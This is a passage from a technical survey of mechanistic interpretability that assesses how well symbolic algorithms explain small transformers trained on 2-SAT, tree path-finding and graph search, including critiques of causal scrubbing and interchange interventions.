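- Component replaceability: N_i+1:n(γ_i(A_i(α_i−1(z)))) = N(x)
- Prefix replaceability: N_i+1:n(γ_i(A_1:i(α_0(x)))) = N(x)

Both equivalence conditions compare the network's internal states with the algorithm's. For a single component, the algorithm's step starts from the network's activations, translated into symbols, and its result must match the component's output. For a prefix, the algorithm starts from the input and performs every step up to that point on its own.

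Equivalence alone could hold for information that the network never uses, because α works much like a probe. The replaceability conditions therefore require the final output to stay the same when γ builds activations from the algorithm's symbolic result alone and the network's remaining components run on them. If the network relies on something that the symbols leave out, some outputs will change.

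Errors can compound across steps, so testing each component separately is not enough. In the component test, every step gets a correct description of the network's state. When the algorithm runs alone, its second step gets the first step's output, including any mistakes. If the steps have equivalence errors ε_1 to ε_k, the error of the whole prefix can be as large as ε_1 + … + ε_k. It can't be larger, because on an input where every step matches, the two computations agree after the first step, hence after the second, and so on. Ten steps with 1% error each therefore have a prefix error of at most 10%, but for a hundred such steps the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

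The same problem affects a definition that Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) give in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. It requires that each component can be rebuilt from its explanation to within a tolerance ε. They argue that rebuilding every part also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is certain when ε is zero, but otherwise small errors in the parts may add up to a large one, so tests of whole prefixes are useful.

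Nobody can run these tests on every formula, so the values of ε come from samples. Palumbo and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which turns the number of mismatches in a sample into an upper limit on the true mismatch rate. For k mismatches in n samples, the limit is the rate p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer equals a small chosen value, such as 5%. For example, if 1,000 samples contain no mismatches, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The limit holds only for formulas drawn the same way as the sample, so it wouldn't cover formulas with twelve clauses or six variables.

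### Reading the clauses

The parser passed the equivalence test almost perfectly when (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x1) count as the same clause. If the two literals must also be in the right order, the error bound is 0.849. One reversed clause out of ten is enough to make the whole formula a mismatch, but the activations still don't preserve the order reliably. The model doesn't need the order, because "or" means the same in both directions.

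Finding out whether the parser keeps the order or discards it requires comparing intermediate states, because both kinds of parser lead to the same answer on every formula. Copying a clause from one formula into another also has the same effect on the answer with either parser.

Replacing the parser's activations with ones built from the correct clauses changed 4.2% of the model's outputs, which is small but about 17 times the model's error rate of 0.24%. Since the clauses were almost always right, the changes must come from translating them back into activations. Either the second block uses some detail that a list of clauses omits, or the constructed activations differ from natural ones in a way that affects its output.

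### Better answers from worse steps

Palumbo and colleagues compared two ways of describing each of the 34 neurons. The first is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "active" or "silent". It can express a rule such as "active if assignment A satisfies the formula, unless B does too". The second is a disjunction, which can only list alternatives, such as "active if A satisfies the formula, or B does, or C does".

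| Description of the neurons | Wrong internal state | Wrong final output |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Disjunctions | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The disjunctions describe the neurons much less accurately than the other description does, but they predict the model's answer better. Anyone who judged the two descriptions only by their outputs would therefore choose the one with more errors in its steps.

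For example, suppose a network has only two such neurons, one active when assignment A satisfies the formula and the other when B does. A researcher describes the B neuron correctly but wrongly describes the A neuron as "active if A or B satisfies the formula". On a formula that only B satisfies, both neurons would be active under this description, but only the B neuron is active in the network. The final OR gives "satisfiable" either way. The wrong description leads to the right answer on every formula, because whenever the A neuron is wrongly predicted to be active, the B neuron really is active.

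Thirty-four neurons can be active or silent in about 17 billion combinations, and an OR gives the same answer for all of them except the one in which every neuron is silent. Most mistakes about individual neurons therefore don't change its answer.

Disjunctions also have a built-in advantage in predicting the final answer. Each alternative in them requires an assignment that satisfies the formula, so they can never make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. If the lists together cover all 32 assignments, the complete description is a correct 2-SAT solver. Any correct solver would disagree with the model on the roughly 0.24% of formulas that the model gets wrong, which is almost the same as the disjunctions' 0.29%. A correct solver that follows chains of if-then rules and never tests an assignment would therefore predict the model's answers about equally well. This means the low output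 error is hardly any evidence that the model tries assignments, and that evidence has to come from the internal comparison.

Decision trees can match a neuron's actual behavior more closely, including its exceptions. But a wrong exception can turn off the only neuron that should be active, or turn one on for a formula with no solution, and either mistake changes the answer.

The 18.2% internal error counts a predicted state as wrong if it is wrong for any neuron. If mistakes were independent, an error rate of 0.6% per neuron would produce that figure, and about 1.1% per neuron would produce the 30.9% error for the disjunctions. These figures fit well with the broad claim that the neurons test assignments, but the exact list of assignments for each neuron is less certain.

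The table's two columns correspond to what Gauderis and colleagues call behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its internal steps also match the model's. The disjunctions do better on behavioural faithfulness and the trees on explanatory faithfulness, so a single faithfulness score would not show this trade-off.

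### Why the activations had to be amplified

The replaceability test for the neurons needed an adjustment. The symbolic state records only whether a neuron is active, so γ has to assign the strength of the activation. The algorithm answers "satisfiable" if it finds a single "true", but the network adds up weighted activations, and one neuron at a typical strength may not contribute enough to produce that answer.

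Formulas with few solutions are common in this task. A clause with two different variables is false under a quarter of all assignments, so a given assignment satisfies ten random clauses with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. The 32 possible assignments therefore include 1.8 solutions on average. Often only a few neurons should be active, and the answer then depends on how strongly they respond.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore amplified the activations that γ inserts, making them large enough for the output to work as an OR. Without amplification the replacements failed, changing 24.9% of outputs by one of the reported error figures and 13.5% by the other.

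The axioms allow this adjustment because they let the researcher choose γ, but it limits the explanation. If the network's last stage computed only an OR of true and false values, ordinary activations would have been enough. The failures suggest that this stage also uses the sizes of the activations, which the symbolic state discards. Amplified activations may also lie outside the range that real formulas produce.

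### Do interchange tests and causal scrubbing miss the steps?

Palumbo and colleagues criticise interchange interventions and causal scrubbing for leaving intermediate states unchecked, since both judge a hypothesis by the final output.

Later work supports this for IIA. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built six small test cases, each pairing a correct explanation with one containing a planted error that is hard or impossible to see from ordinary observation. IIA detected the error in two of the six, and related measures that compare a wider set of variables detected two more. Detecting the last two required also disturbing parts of the system that the explanation treated as irrelevant.

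The same work offers some support for causal tests. Méloux and colleagues compared over thirty measures across ten simulated systems, from gases to a computer processor, and the measures based on interventions best separated valid from invalid explanations. Their own measure, which also disturbs supposedly irrelevant parts, passed all six tests. But they designed the tests and the measure together, so this perfect score is less impressive than one on somebody else's tests would be.

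Defenders can also answer that the criticism applies to one particular score, not to causal abstraction itself. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction with a similarity function that the researcher chooses, which can compare every variable in the algorithm with its counterpart in the network. IIA is the special case in which the function compares only the output variables. A researcher who wants to check the intermediate states can choose a different function and keep the rest of the framework. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines an even stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each of the algorithm's mechanisms must also correspond to its own part of the network.

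Even output-based swaps can expose wrong steps if the hypothesis is detailed enough. In the imaginary network with two neurons, suppose the base is an unsatisfiable formula, the source is a formula that only B satisfies, and only the A neuron is swapped. Under the wrong description, this neuron is active on the source, so the answer should change to "satisfiable". In the network, it is inactive on the source, so the answer stays "unsatisfiable". Ordinary inputs could never reveal the mistake because the description's errors about the two neurons cancel out, but this swap reveals it by changing one neuron without the other.

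There has been a similar debate about causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that computes whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1, for digits from 1 to 9. Scrubbing accepts, with a loss of 0, the hypothesis that the program computes whether x0 is greater than x1, because the two comparisons always give the same answer. But the program never compares x0 and x1 directly. One of the method's developers replied that scrubbing checks only whether each node in a hypothesis gives the right outputs for its inputs. A hypothesis with a single node for "sorts the list" would fit any sorting method, but one that split quicksort into several nodes would fail the test on a network that used mergesort.

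That reply does not address another problem raised in the same article, that errors can cancel. In the article's example, a program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is +1 or −1, but mistakenly adds 2 to the total. Scrubbing tests the false hypothesis that the last entry is irrelevant by replacing it with the last entry from another list. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calculates that the error then drops to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter and stays at 2 in the rest. The average is still 2, so the recovered loss is 100%. Looking at the loss on each input instead of the average would show that the hypothesis is false.

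So a sufficiently detailed hypothesis and a score for each input largely answer the criticism. Output-based tests still can't detect differences, such as the order of the literals, that don't affect the answer no matter what one swaps. Such differences matter for knowing what the model represents, though not for predicting its answers.

Interchange interventions can in turn reveal errors that the four axioms miss, because the axioms only insert the state that the algorithm computes for the same input. Suppose a network solves nested equality and stores the results of both comparisons in neurons that have no effect on later layers. Another neuron in the same layer already holds the final answer, and only that neuron affects the output. A researcher could have α read the two comparisons and γ write them back together with the matching final answer. All four axioms would then hold without error,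 although the network never uses the stored comparisons. An interchange intervention would show that the explanation is wrong, because replacing one stored comparison with its value from another input would leave the network's output unchanged even where the algorithm's answer changes.

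## A transformer that finds paths in trees by working back from the goal

The 2-SAT transformer tests its assignments in parallel in one layer. Other algorithms repeat one step, each time starting from the previous result, and a network that runs one of these should hold successive results in successive layers. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues found such a sequence in a small transformer (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, 2024). Their reference algorithm was a graph traversal, which moves from node to node along the edges of a graph.

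The graphs were trees, in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. Each tree had 16 nodes, and no node had more than two children. The model read a shuffled list of the 15 edges, then a goal and the root. The goal was always a leaf, which is a node without children. The model then had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

The transformer had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 random trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. More than 10¹⁷ such trees exist, so it can't have memorised them all.

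Nodes with two children are difficult because the model has to work out which child leads to the goal before it writes the next node, without writing out intermediate steps. Going up from the goal is easier because each node has only one parent.

### One tree, layer by layer

An example tree has the edges 7→2, 7→5, 2→4, 2→9, 4→1 and 5→3. The root is 7 and the goal is 1, so the correct path is 7, 2, 4, 1. The prompt gives each edge as two tokens, the parent and then the child. The last token of the prompt is the root, and the model computes its next output at that position.

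| Layer | What the attention head does | Node it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins each edge at its child token, and copies the goal | 1 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends at 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends at 2 | 7 |

Node 7 is the path's current node, so the climb ends there, and the answer is the node just below it, 2. The model outputs 2, which becomes the new last token, then starts again from the goal to find the next node.

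An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from the others and attends most to the positions whose keys best match. In layer 3, the query contains node 4 and each edge's key contains its child node, so the head attends to the edge that ends at 4. It then copies the parent, which layer 1 has stored at the same position. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head because it reverses an induction head, a well-known component of language models. If A came before B earlier in the text, an induction head at a later A copies B, while a deduction head at a later B copies A.

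Because the first layer joins edges, a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, or five in this case. The climb can also end early. When the goal is only four edges away, the head in the sixth layer does not act as a deduction head. The algorithm as stated has no step for detecting that the climb has reached the goal, so this part of the computation remains unexplained.

### Searches that start before the goal appears

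Five edges are often not enough. Counting the possible binary trees with 16 nodes shows that, if each is equally likely, roughly half of all paths from root to leaf are longer than five edges.

For these paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions whose own content is no longer needed, such as commas or parent tokens that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Each one picks up some node of the tree in the first layer, and the deduction heads climb from there just as they climb from the goal. Later layers copy the resulting subpaths to the last position.

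Suppose the goal is eight edges below the root, and number the nodes on the path from 0 at the root to 8 at the goal. After four layers, the last position has collected nodes 8, 7, 6 and 5. A register token that started from node 5 has collected 5, 4, 3 and 2. The two subpaths overlap at node 5, so copying the second one to the last position extends the climb to node 2 in one layer. One more step gives node 1, the correct output.

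The node from which a register token starts its search depends little on the tree's structure. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, wherever that node is in the tree, but starts from another if node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. The starting node can't depend on the goal either, because the goal comes after the edge list and a token can draw only on earlier tokens. Some of these searches will therefore be useless for any given question.

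A register token can use only the edges listed before it, so the order of the list matters. The model trained on shuffled lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only lists that start with the lowest edges and go up level by level to the root. A random shuffle almost never produces this order. In preliminary checks on other orders, they saw similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The main climb should be less sensitive to order because the last position can use every edge.

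### A fallback that ignores the goal

The model also has a rule for guessing the next node. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its parent node and lowers the score of its child. The model also lowers the scores of nodes already on the path.

In the small tree, with the path at node 7, we can count each of these effects as one point. Node 2 gains two points from its edges to 4 and 9, and node 5 gains one from its edge to 3. Node 4 gains one and loses one. The leaves 1, 3 and 9 lose one each. The rule favours the two children of node 7 because neither is a leaf. Node 2 scores highest in this simplified count, which is correct for goal 1, but it would also score highest if the goal were 3, which is below node 5.

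The rule works better on long paths. A path of 12 edges takes up 13 of the 16 nodes, so only three remain for side branches. Many side branches are then single leaves, and avoiding leaves is enough to stay on the path.

### How strong the evidence is

The weakest evidence comes from probes. A probe's F1 score is 1 if it finds every correct item and reports no false ones. At an edge's child token, a probe for the whole edge scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent token, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because the child comes later in the text. The score of a probe for the goal at the current path position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

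Probes also found the information that the other two mechanisms use. The researchers used the attention patterns to work out which subpath each register token should hold, and a probe recovered these subpaths after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. For the current node's children, the F1 score was 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6, which fits a rule that operates in the last two layers.

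Activation patching showed that the model uses the register tokens. The researchers replaced the activations at these positions after layer 4 with activations from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a clear effect beyond that. Because the swap replaced everything at those positions, it can't show by itself that the subpaths caused the effect. The results also indicated that predictions on long paths depend on more than the register tokens, and the leaf rule is one of the other influences.

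The researchers tested the climb with causal scrubbing. They hypothesized that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. If so, the layer 3 head's outputs should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node two edges above the goal, however much the trees differ elsewhere. They swapped the outputs of individual heads between such trees and recovered close to 100% of the model's performance for paths of up to five edges.

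A head with no influence on the answer would also score 100%, regardless of the hypothesis about its role. The result is convincing because it agrees with the attention patterns, which show the last position attending to one edge after another up the tree. For the first two layers, the researchers could also calculate from the weights which tokens attend to which. The MLPs made this calculation intractable for later layers, so the evidence for deduction heads there comes mostly from scrubbing.

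### Where the climb stops describing the model

On paths longer than five edges, the hypothesis still explains most of what the heads in the first four layers do. But scrubbing the heads in layers 5 and 6 makes the model assign high probability to wrong answers.

This is probably because these two heads now bring in subpaths from register tokens and apply the leaf rule, so their outputs depend on parts of the tree that the two trees in a swap don't share. The inserted activations are normal for the other tree, and they can push just as strongly towards a next node that suits that tree. The swap therefore supplies wrong information instead of just removing information, as setting the heads to zero would.

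The recovered loss penalises such errors heavily. Its baseline here is a model that gives all 35 possible tokens the same probability, which has a loss of ln 35, or 3.56. If a scrubbed model gave the correct node a probability of 0.1%, its loss would be 6.91. With an original loss near 0, the recovered share would be (6.91 − 3.56)/(0 − 3.56), or −94%. This negative score would reveal a confident error that the baseline of shuffled labels described earlier can hide.

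"Deduction head" is therefore a good name for the heads in layers 2 to 4, but the heads in layers 5 and 6 fit it only on some inputs. The head in layer 6 has an edge to climb only when the goal is exactly five edges away. If the goal is closer, the climb has already finished, and if it is further away, the head often does something else.

The limit applies to each prediction rather than to the whole tree, because the goal gets closer as the model writes the path. On a path of nine edges, the simple climb describes the last five predictions but can't account for the first four. Of those four, only the ones at nodes with two children require a choice.

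The model is also accurate on paths longer than five edges, where this description fails. If half of the test paths were this long and every error fell on one of them, the model would still get over 99% of the long paths right. Register tokens and the leaf rule presumably explain much of this success, but the experiments tested these mechanisms separately, so we don't know how much they explain together.

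### What later work has confirmed and revised

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, found the same arrangement of layers in a three-layer transformer trained to start from a given symbol and follow two links in a list. The first layer joined the symbols of each link, and each later layer followed one link. They also set the weights of an eight-layer model by formula, and it followed seven links without training. Working back from the goal thus seems to be one case of a general way to follow links, with the direction depending on the task.

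There is weaker evidence that other models also favour working back from the goal. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a centre and the model must name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal. When their eight-layer transformer solved graphs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the edges between the goal and the centre. They did not test this with interventions, so this finding is less certain than the scrubbing result.

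Their model learned the task for branches of three edges but failed at four, although its eight layers are enough to climb seven. Training seems to be the obstacle. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used star graphs with branches of four edges. With two branches, models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, stayed at 50% accuracy. Models trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100%. Next-token training did begin to work on small binary trees.

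Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) offer an explanation in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, based on the same 16-node trees. They argue that training on full paths works as a curriculum. Predicting the last node of a path takes almost no search and each earlier node takes a little more, so every example contains both easy and hard problems. Without the full paths, their models failed to learn the task unless the data contained biases they could exploit. A star graph provides no such curriculum, because only the first node requires a search.

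A transformer that can write out its steps doesn't need multiple layers to find the path. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that a one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it. One of its two heads finds the next node, while the other tracks whether the path is going up or down. Brinkmann's model had to work out the upward path internally because its first output was already a step down from the root.

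Later work also showed that the limit of L − 1 edges applies to climbing one edge at a time, not to transformers in general. If a transformer stores, for each node, a record of the nodes reachable from it, combining two records can double the distance covered in each layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found this method in models trained on more general graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proved that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) edges, which is nine for six layers. The subpath merging in Brinkmann's model is a limited form of this method, because it works only when a register token happens to have started from a useful node.

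Ma and Sojoudi also point out that trees hardly require search, since there is at most one path between any two nodes. A general directed graph can have cycles and dead ends, so a search algorithm has to keep track of the nodes it has visited and sometimes backtrack. Brinkmann's model does not need to do either when it works up the tree from the goal, so its success is not evidence that a transformer can learn to do these things.

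## Transformers that search general graphs by merging reachable sets

In a general directed graph, a node can have several parents, so a search backward from the goal can branch at every step. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues trained small transformers to search such graphs, which had dead ends but no cycles. The model was given a list of edges, a start and a goal, and had to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

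One of their examples has the edges 8→3, 8→4, 3→6, 4→1 and 2→3. The start is 8 and the goal is 6. The answer is 3, because node 4 leads only to node 1.

### The same problem as a proof

The example becomes a logic problem if each node stands for a statement and each edge for a rule. Node 8 could be "Alice is a mammal", node 3 "Alice is warm-blooded" and node 6 "Alice can shiver". The edge 8→3 would be the rule "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded". The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal, and the first step is to show that she is warm-blooded (node 3).

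This approach works for any set of rules of the form "if P then Q". Each rule needs only one earlier statement, so a proof is a chain of statements, or a path in the graph. The approach would not work for a rule such as "if P and Q then R", because proving R requires both P and Q, whereas a graph search reaches a node as soon as it reaches any one of its parents.

The reference algorithm's internal variables can therefore be described as the sets of nodes reachable from each node or, equivalently, the sets of statements that follow from each statement. Merging two sets amounts to deriving new rules, which *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) calls rule synthesis. For example, from A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, one pass over the rules gives A→C, B→D and C→E, and a second pass combines A→C with C→E into A→E.

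Saparov and colleagues also trained models on edges written as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Training went much as it did with numbers, but they examined the internal computation only in models trained on numbers.

### Training data that require a search

The difficulty of a problem depends on its lookahead, the number of steps a model must search before it can choose the next node. It equals the length of the path to the goal or the longest competing branch, whichever is shorter, because a model can also find the answer by ruling out every other branch. In the example, the lookahead is 2.

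Random graphs are poor training data for search. When Saparov and colleagues gave each node one to four random parents, the lookahead was usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. They built a "balanced" set of graphs in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common. For each graph, they laid a chain of the chosen length from start to goal and added at least one competing branch that was no shorter. They also added a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with random links, so that a model could not find the answer just by counting the edges at each node.

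The transformer had six layers with one attention head each and a hidden size of 16. Unlike in the language models described earlier, each position could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Each token entered the model as two lists, one for its symbol and one for its position, and each list was all zeros except for a single 1. These lists are much longer than 16 numbers, so the hidden size presumably refers to extra working space.

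The model trained on 883 million examples of balanced graphs with up to 41 nodes was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead. The accuracy of a model trained on random graphs dropped from 93% at lookahead 4 to 26% at lookahead 5. A third model, trained only on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12, was 96% accurate at lookahead 14, 84% at 15 and 50% at 19. Only two full branches fit into the graph at such lookaheads, so guessing would give about 50%.

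### Eight edges in four layers

Saparov and colleagues hypothesised that the model uses what they call the path-merging algorithm, which searches from all nodes at once. Each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps. In every layer, attention copies the set stored for a node at the edge of this set and merges the two.

Take a path of eight edges with nodes numbered 0 to 8. At first, each node's vector contains only the node itself.

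| Layer | Node 0 copies from | Node 0's set afterwards | Node 4's set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | node 1 | 0–1 | 4–5 |
| 2 | node 1 | 0–2 | 4–6 |
| 3 | node 2 | 0–4 | 4–8 |
| 4 | node 4 | 0–8 | 4–8 |

The first layer joins the ends of each edge, and each later layer can double the distance covered. In the fourth layer, node 0's set can grow from reaching node 4 to reaching node 8, because node 4's set already includes node 8. Six layers could cover 32 edges. The model that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed climbs one edge per layer, and would need nine layers for eight edges without its register tokens.

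The model trained on all lookaheads closely follows the pattern in the table, but in the opposite direction. In 100 graphs with lookahead 9, nodes on the path copied mostly from the node one step before them in layers 1 and 2, two steps before them in layer 3 and four steps before them in layer 4. Each node's vector thus collected the nodes that lead to that node. In the model trained up to lookahead 12, layers 1 and 4 seemed to work backwards and layers 2 and 3 forwards. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random initial weights.

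Reach can grow faster than doubling with each layer. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that L layers can follow between 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) links, depending on how the input is arranged, because one position can sometimes merge with two others at once. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), trained models with two and three layers were over 99% accurate at judging whether two nodes were connected at distances below 3^L, but became unreliable above that. The nine edges that Ma and Sojoudi proved possible for six layers are also not a maximum, since their construction uses two layers to set up the sets and one to choose the next node, leaving only three for doubling.

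### Rebuilding the computation for one input

Saparov and colleagues tested the hypothesis by reconstructing what the model did on individual inputs. The model has six layers and 128 positions, so each input involves about 98,000 attention weights. Their method picks out the few that matter.

The method starts with an ordinary run and works backwards from the last position of the last layer. The researchers set each attention weight there to zero and check whether the score of the model's answer falls by more than α = 0.4. A fall of 0.4 divides the odds of that answer against any other by about 1.5. They also raise each weight to the largest value in its row, because a head sometimes conveys information by attending to every position except one. If no weight passes the threshold, they keep those with the largest effect.

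They do the same in earlier layers, where a weight counts as important if changing it lowers the answer's score enough or noticeably changes a later weight they have already marked as important.

Next, the researchers test why each important attention weight is high or low. Suppose that in layer 3 the position for node 0 attends to the position for node 2, as in the table. The researchers replace every 2 in the input with an unused number and run the model again, with the attention patterns of the earlier layers frozen. They combine the new query from node 0 with the original key from node 2, and then the original query with the new key. If the match gets worse in both cases, both vectors contain information about node 2 and the head uses it to connect them. They also test each position in the input this way, by deleting its position marker. A change in the match counts if it exceeds √d/10,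 where d is the size of the model's vectors. Attention normally divides the match by √d before exponentiating it, so this threshold corresponds to a change of only about 10% in one weight relative to the others.

The last step combines these operations into a graph. At the start, each position contains only its own symbol and its place in the list. An operation is explainable if the two positions it connects already contain the information it depends on. The receiving position then contains the information from both. The method identifies explainable operations layer by layer, then traces back from the output to keep only those that lead from the input to the answer.

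The method doesn't assume path-merging until the next step, when the researchers keep only the operations that merge overlapping sets or copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. An input counts as "explained" if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken sequence of merges carries information from that node's token to the last position.

### The test on 2,000 inputs

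Saparov and colleagues applied the method to 100 random graphs and to 100 balanced graphs at each lookahead from 1 to 19. For the model trained on all lookaheads, path-merging explained between 92% and 99% of the inputs at every lookahead. For an untrained network with random weights, path-merging explained 5% of the inputs at lookahead 1 and none at any other lookahead.

This looks like strong support, but the shares of explained inputs are worth comparing with the same models' accuracy. All figures are percentages.

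| Lookahead | Trained up to 20: correct | Explained | Trained up to 12: correct | Explained | Trained on random graphs: correct | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 76 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 26 | 88 |
| 8 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 97 | 31 | 79 |
| 12 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 40 | 59 |
| 14 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 97 | 51 | 44 |
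| 15 | 99 | 93 | 84 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| 17 | 98 | 94 | 53 | 87 | 52 | 55 |
| 19 | 98 | 92 | 50 | 84 | 52 | 67 |

At lookahead 5, the model trained on random graphs answered only 26% of inputs correctly, yet path-merging "explained" 88% of them. If the two samples are comparable, at least 62% of inputs were explained but answered wrongly. For the model trained up to lookahead 12, the same calculation gives at least 34% at lookahead 17.

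So an input counts as explained if the method finds a route for the relevant information, whether or not the model uses that information to choose correctly. The published shares fit two readings. The model may collect the whole path and then fail to select the right neighbour of the start, or the criterion may be so lenient that it accepts sequences of merges that don't amount to a working search.

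### Merges that stop short

A merge is maximal if it combines the largest sets available in that layer. In the model trained on all lookaheads, 69% to 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, the range was 65% to 80%.

Training puts little pressure on the models to double the distance their sets cover at every layer. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 has six layers, and five layers of perfect doubling would already cover 16 edges. Its sets could, for instance, extend to 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and finally 14 edges. It would then answer every training example correctly but fail at lookaheads of 15 or more. Saparov and colleagues give this kind of spare capacity as the reason that the model doesn't fully generalise to longer lookaheads.

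The paper's measurements don't fit this explanation well, though it is plausible. If the sets no longer reached far enough, the unbroken sequences of merges should disappear as accuracy falls. Between lookaheads 14 and 19, accuracy fell from 96% to 50%, while the share of explained inputs fell only from 97% to 84%. The share of maximal merges stayed between 78% and 80%. The failure therefore seems to depend on something these counts don't measure, such as which merges fall short or how the model reads out the answer.

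### Does the model depend on the merges?

The method goes further than a probe because it keeps only operations that, when changed, affected the answer or another important operation. But many small effects don't show that the merges together produce the answer. The method also discards important operations that fit neither category, and it can count an input as explained no matter how many it discards. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

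The results also depend on the thresholds. Lowering α keeps more operations, which makes an unbroken sequence easier to find. The effect of lowering the match threshold is harder to predict, because each operation then depends on more information but can also pass more on. Saparov and colleagues used one setting throughout. The untrained network shows that this setting doesn't find path-merging everywhere, but a random network is a weak control because it has no organised way of moving information. A network that solves the task by a different known method would be a better control.

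An interchange intervention would test the hypothesis more directly. Suppose the start has two neighbours, A and B, and only A leads to the goal. One could replace the set stored for A with its set from a graph in which A doesn't lead to the goal, and replace the set stored for B with its set from a graph in which B does. If the model uses these sets to choose its answer, the answer should change from A to B. Saparov and colleagues did not run this experiment. It would require a more specific hypothesis than theirs, which allows both directions of search and merges of any size.

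### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models to search graphs of up to 50 nodes, with 14 random starting points for each maximum size. After 236 million examples, the share of runs that had learned the training task fell quickly towards zero as the graphs got larger.

The models trained on graphs of up to 31 nodes had between 0.9 million and 60.4 million parameters. The larger ones got through the early phase of training faster, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to solve the task. Even the largest model is tiny by the standards of language models, so the result doesn't rule out an improvement at much greater scale.

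Xu and colleagues argue that the mixture of short and long lookaheads in the balanced graphs worked as a curriculum, as full paths may have done for the tree models. When they trained larger models on star graphs of a single depth, without easier cases, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to search five steps but not six. GPT-5.4 managed seven from a few examples in the prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. Some models trained on five steps could solve problems of up to eight, although training them directly on six, seven or eight steps never got them above chance. The six-layer transformer shows that a small network can carry out a long search, but a network may not learn to do so unless its training data include easier searches.

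Training models to write out the search has given mixed results. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer models to predict each step of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backtracks. These models also struggled on larger graphs, and adding parameters gave no advantage after accounting for the extra computation. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the goal, and these models solved star graphs of 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Star graphs are easier because the path back from the goal never branches.

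Ma and Sojoudi later proved that two layers are enough for depth-first search on any directed graph, including those with cycles. One head gives a high score to unvisited neighbours of the current node, and another gives a lower score to the node to return to, so the model backtracks only when it has nowhere new to go. They also proved that training can find this solution. In their experiment, a model trained on a single graph with its nodes renumbered at random eventually chose a valid step in all 64,325 test situations from 300 new graphs. But they fixed the first layer by hand and chose favourable starting weights for the second, so this doesn't show that ordinary training would succeed.

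Larger models do help in some cases where the graph isn't in the prompt. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on yes-or-no questions about whether one node of a fixed graph leads to another. Larger models generalised better to new pairs of nodes on grids, where all edges along each axis run in the same direction, but showed no comparable gain on graphs made of separate chains. A model can answer the grid questions without merging sets, by giving each node coordinates and checking that no coordinate decreases from start to goal.

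## Graph tasks solved without the expected traversal

Roy and Saparov suggest that their models failed on separate chains because these, unlike grids, have no simple coordinates for a model to compare. Transformers trained to judge connectivity also had trouble with separate chains, because they had learned to rely partly on counting each node's neighbours. In a study of shortest paths, the network seems to choose edges by their distance from the goal in a learned space, though the evidence is weaker.

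### Connectivity from matrix powers

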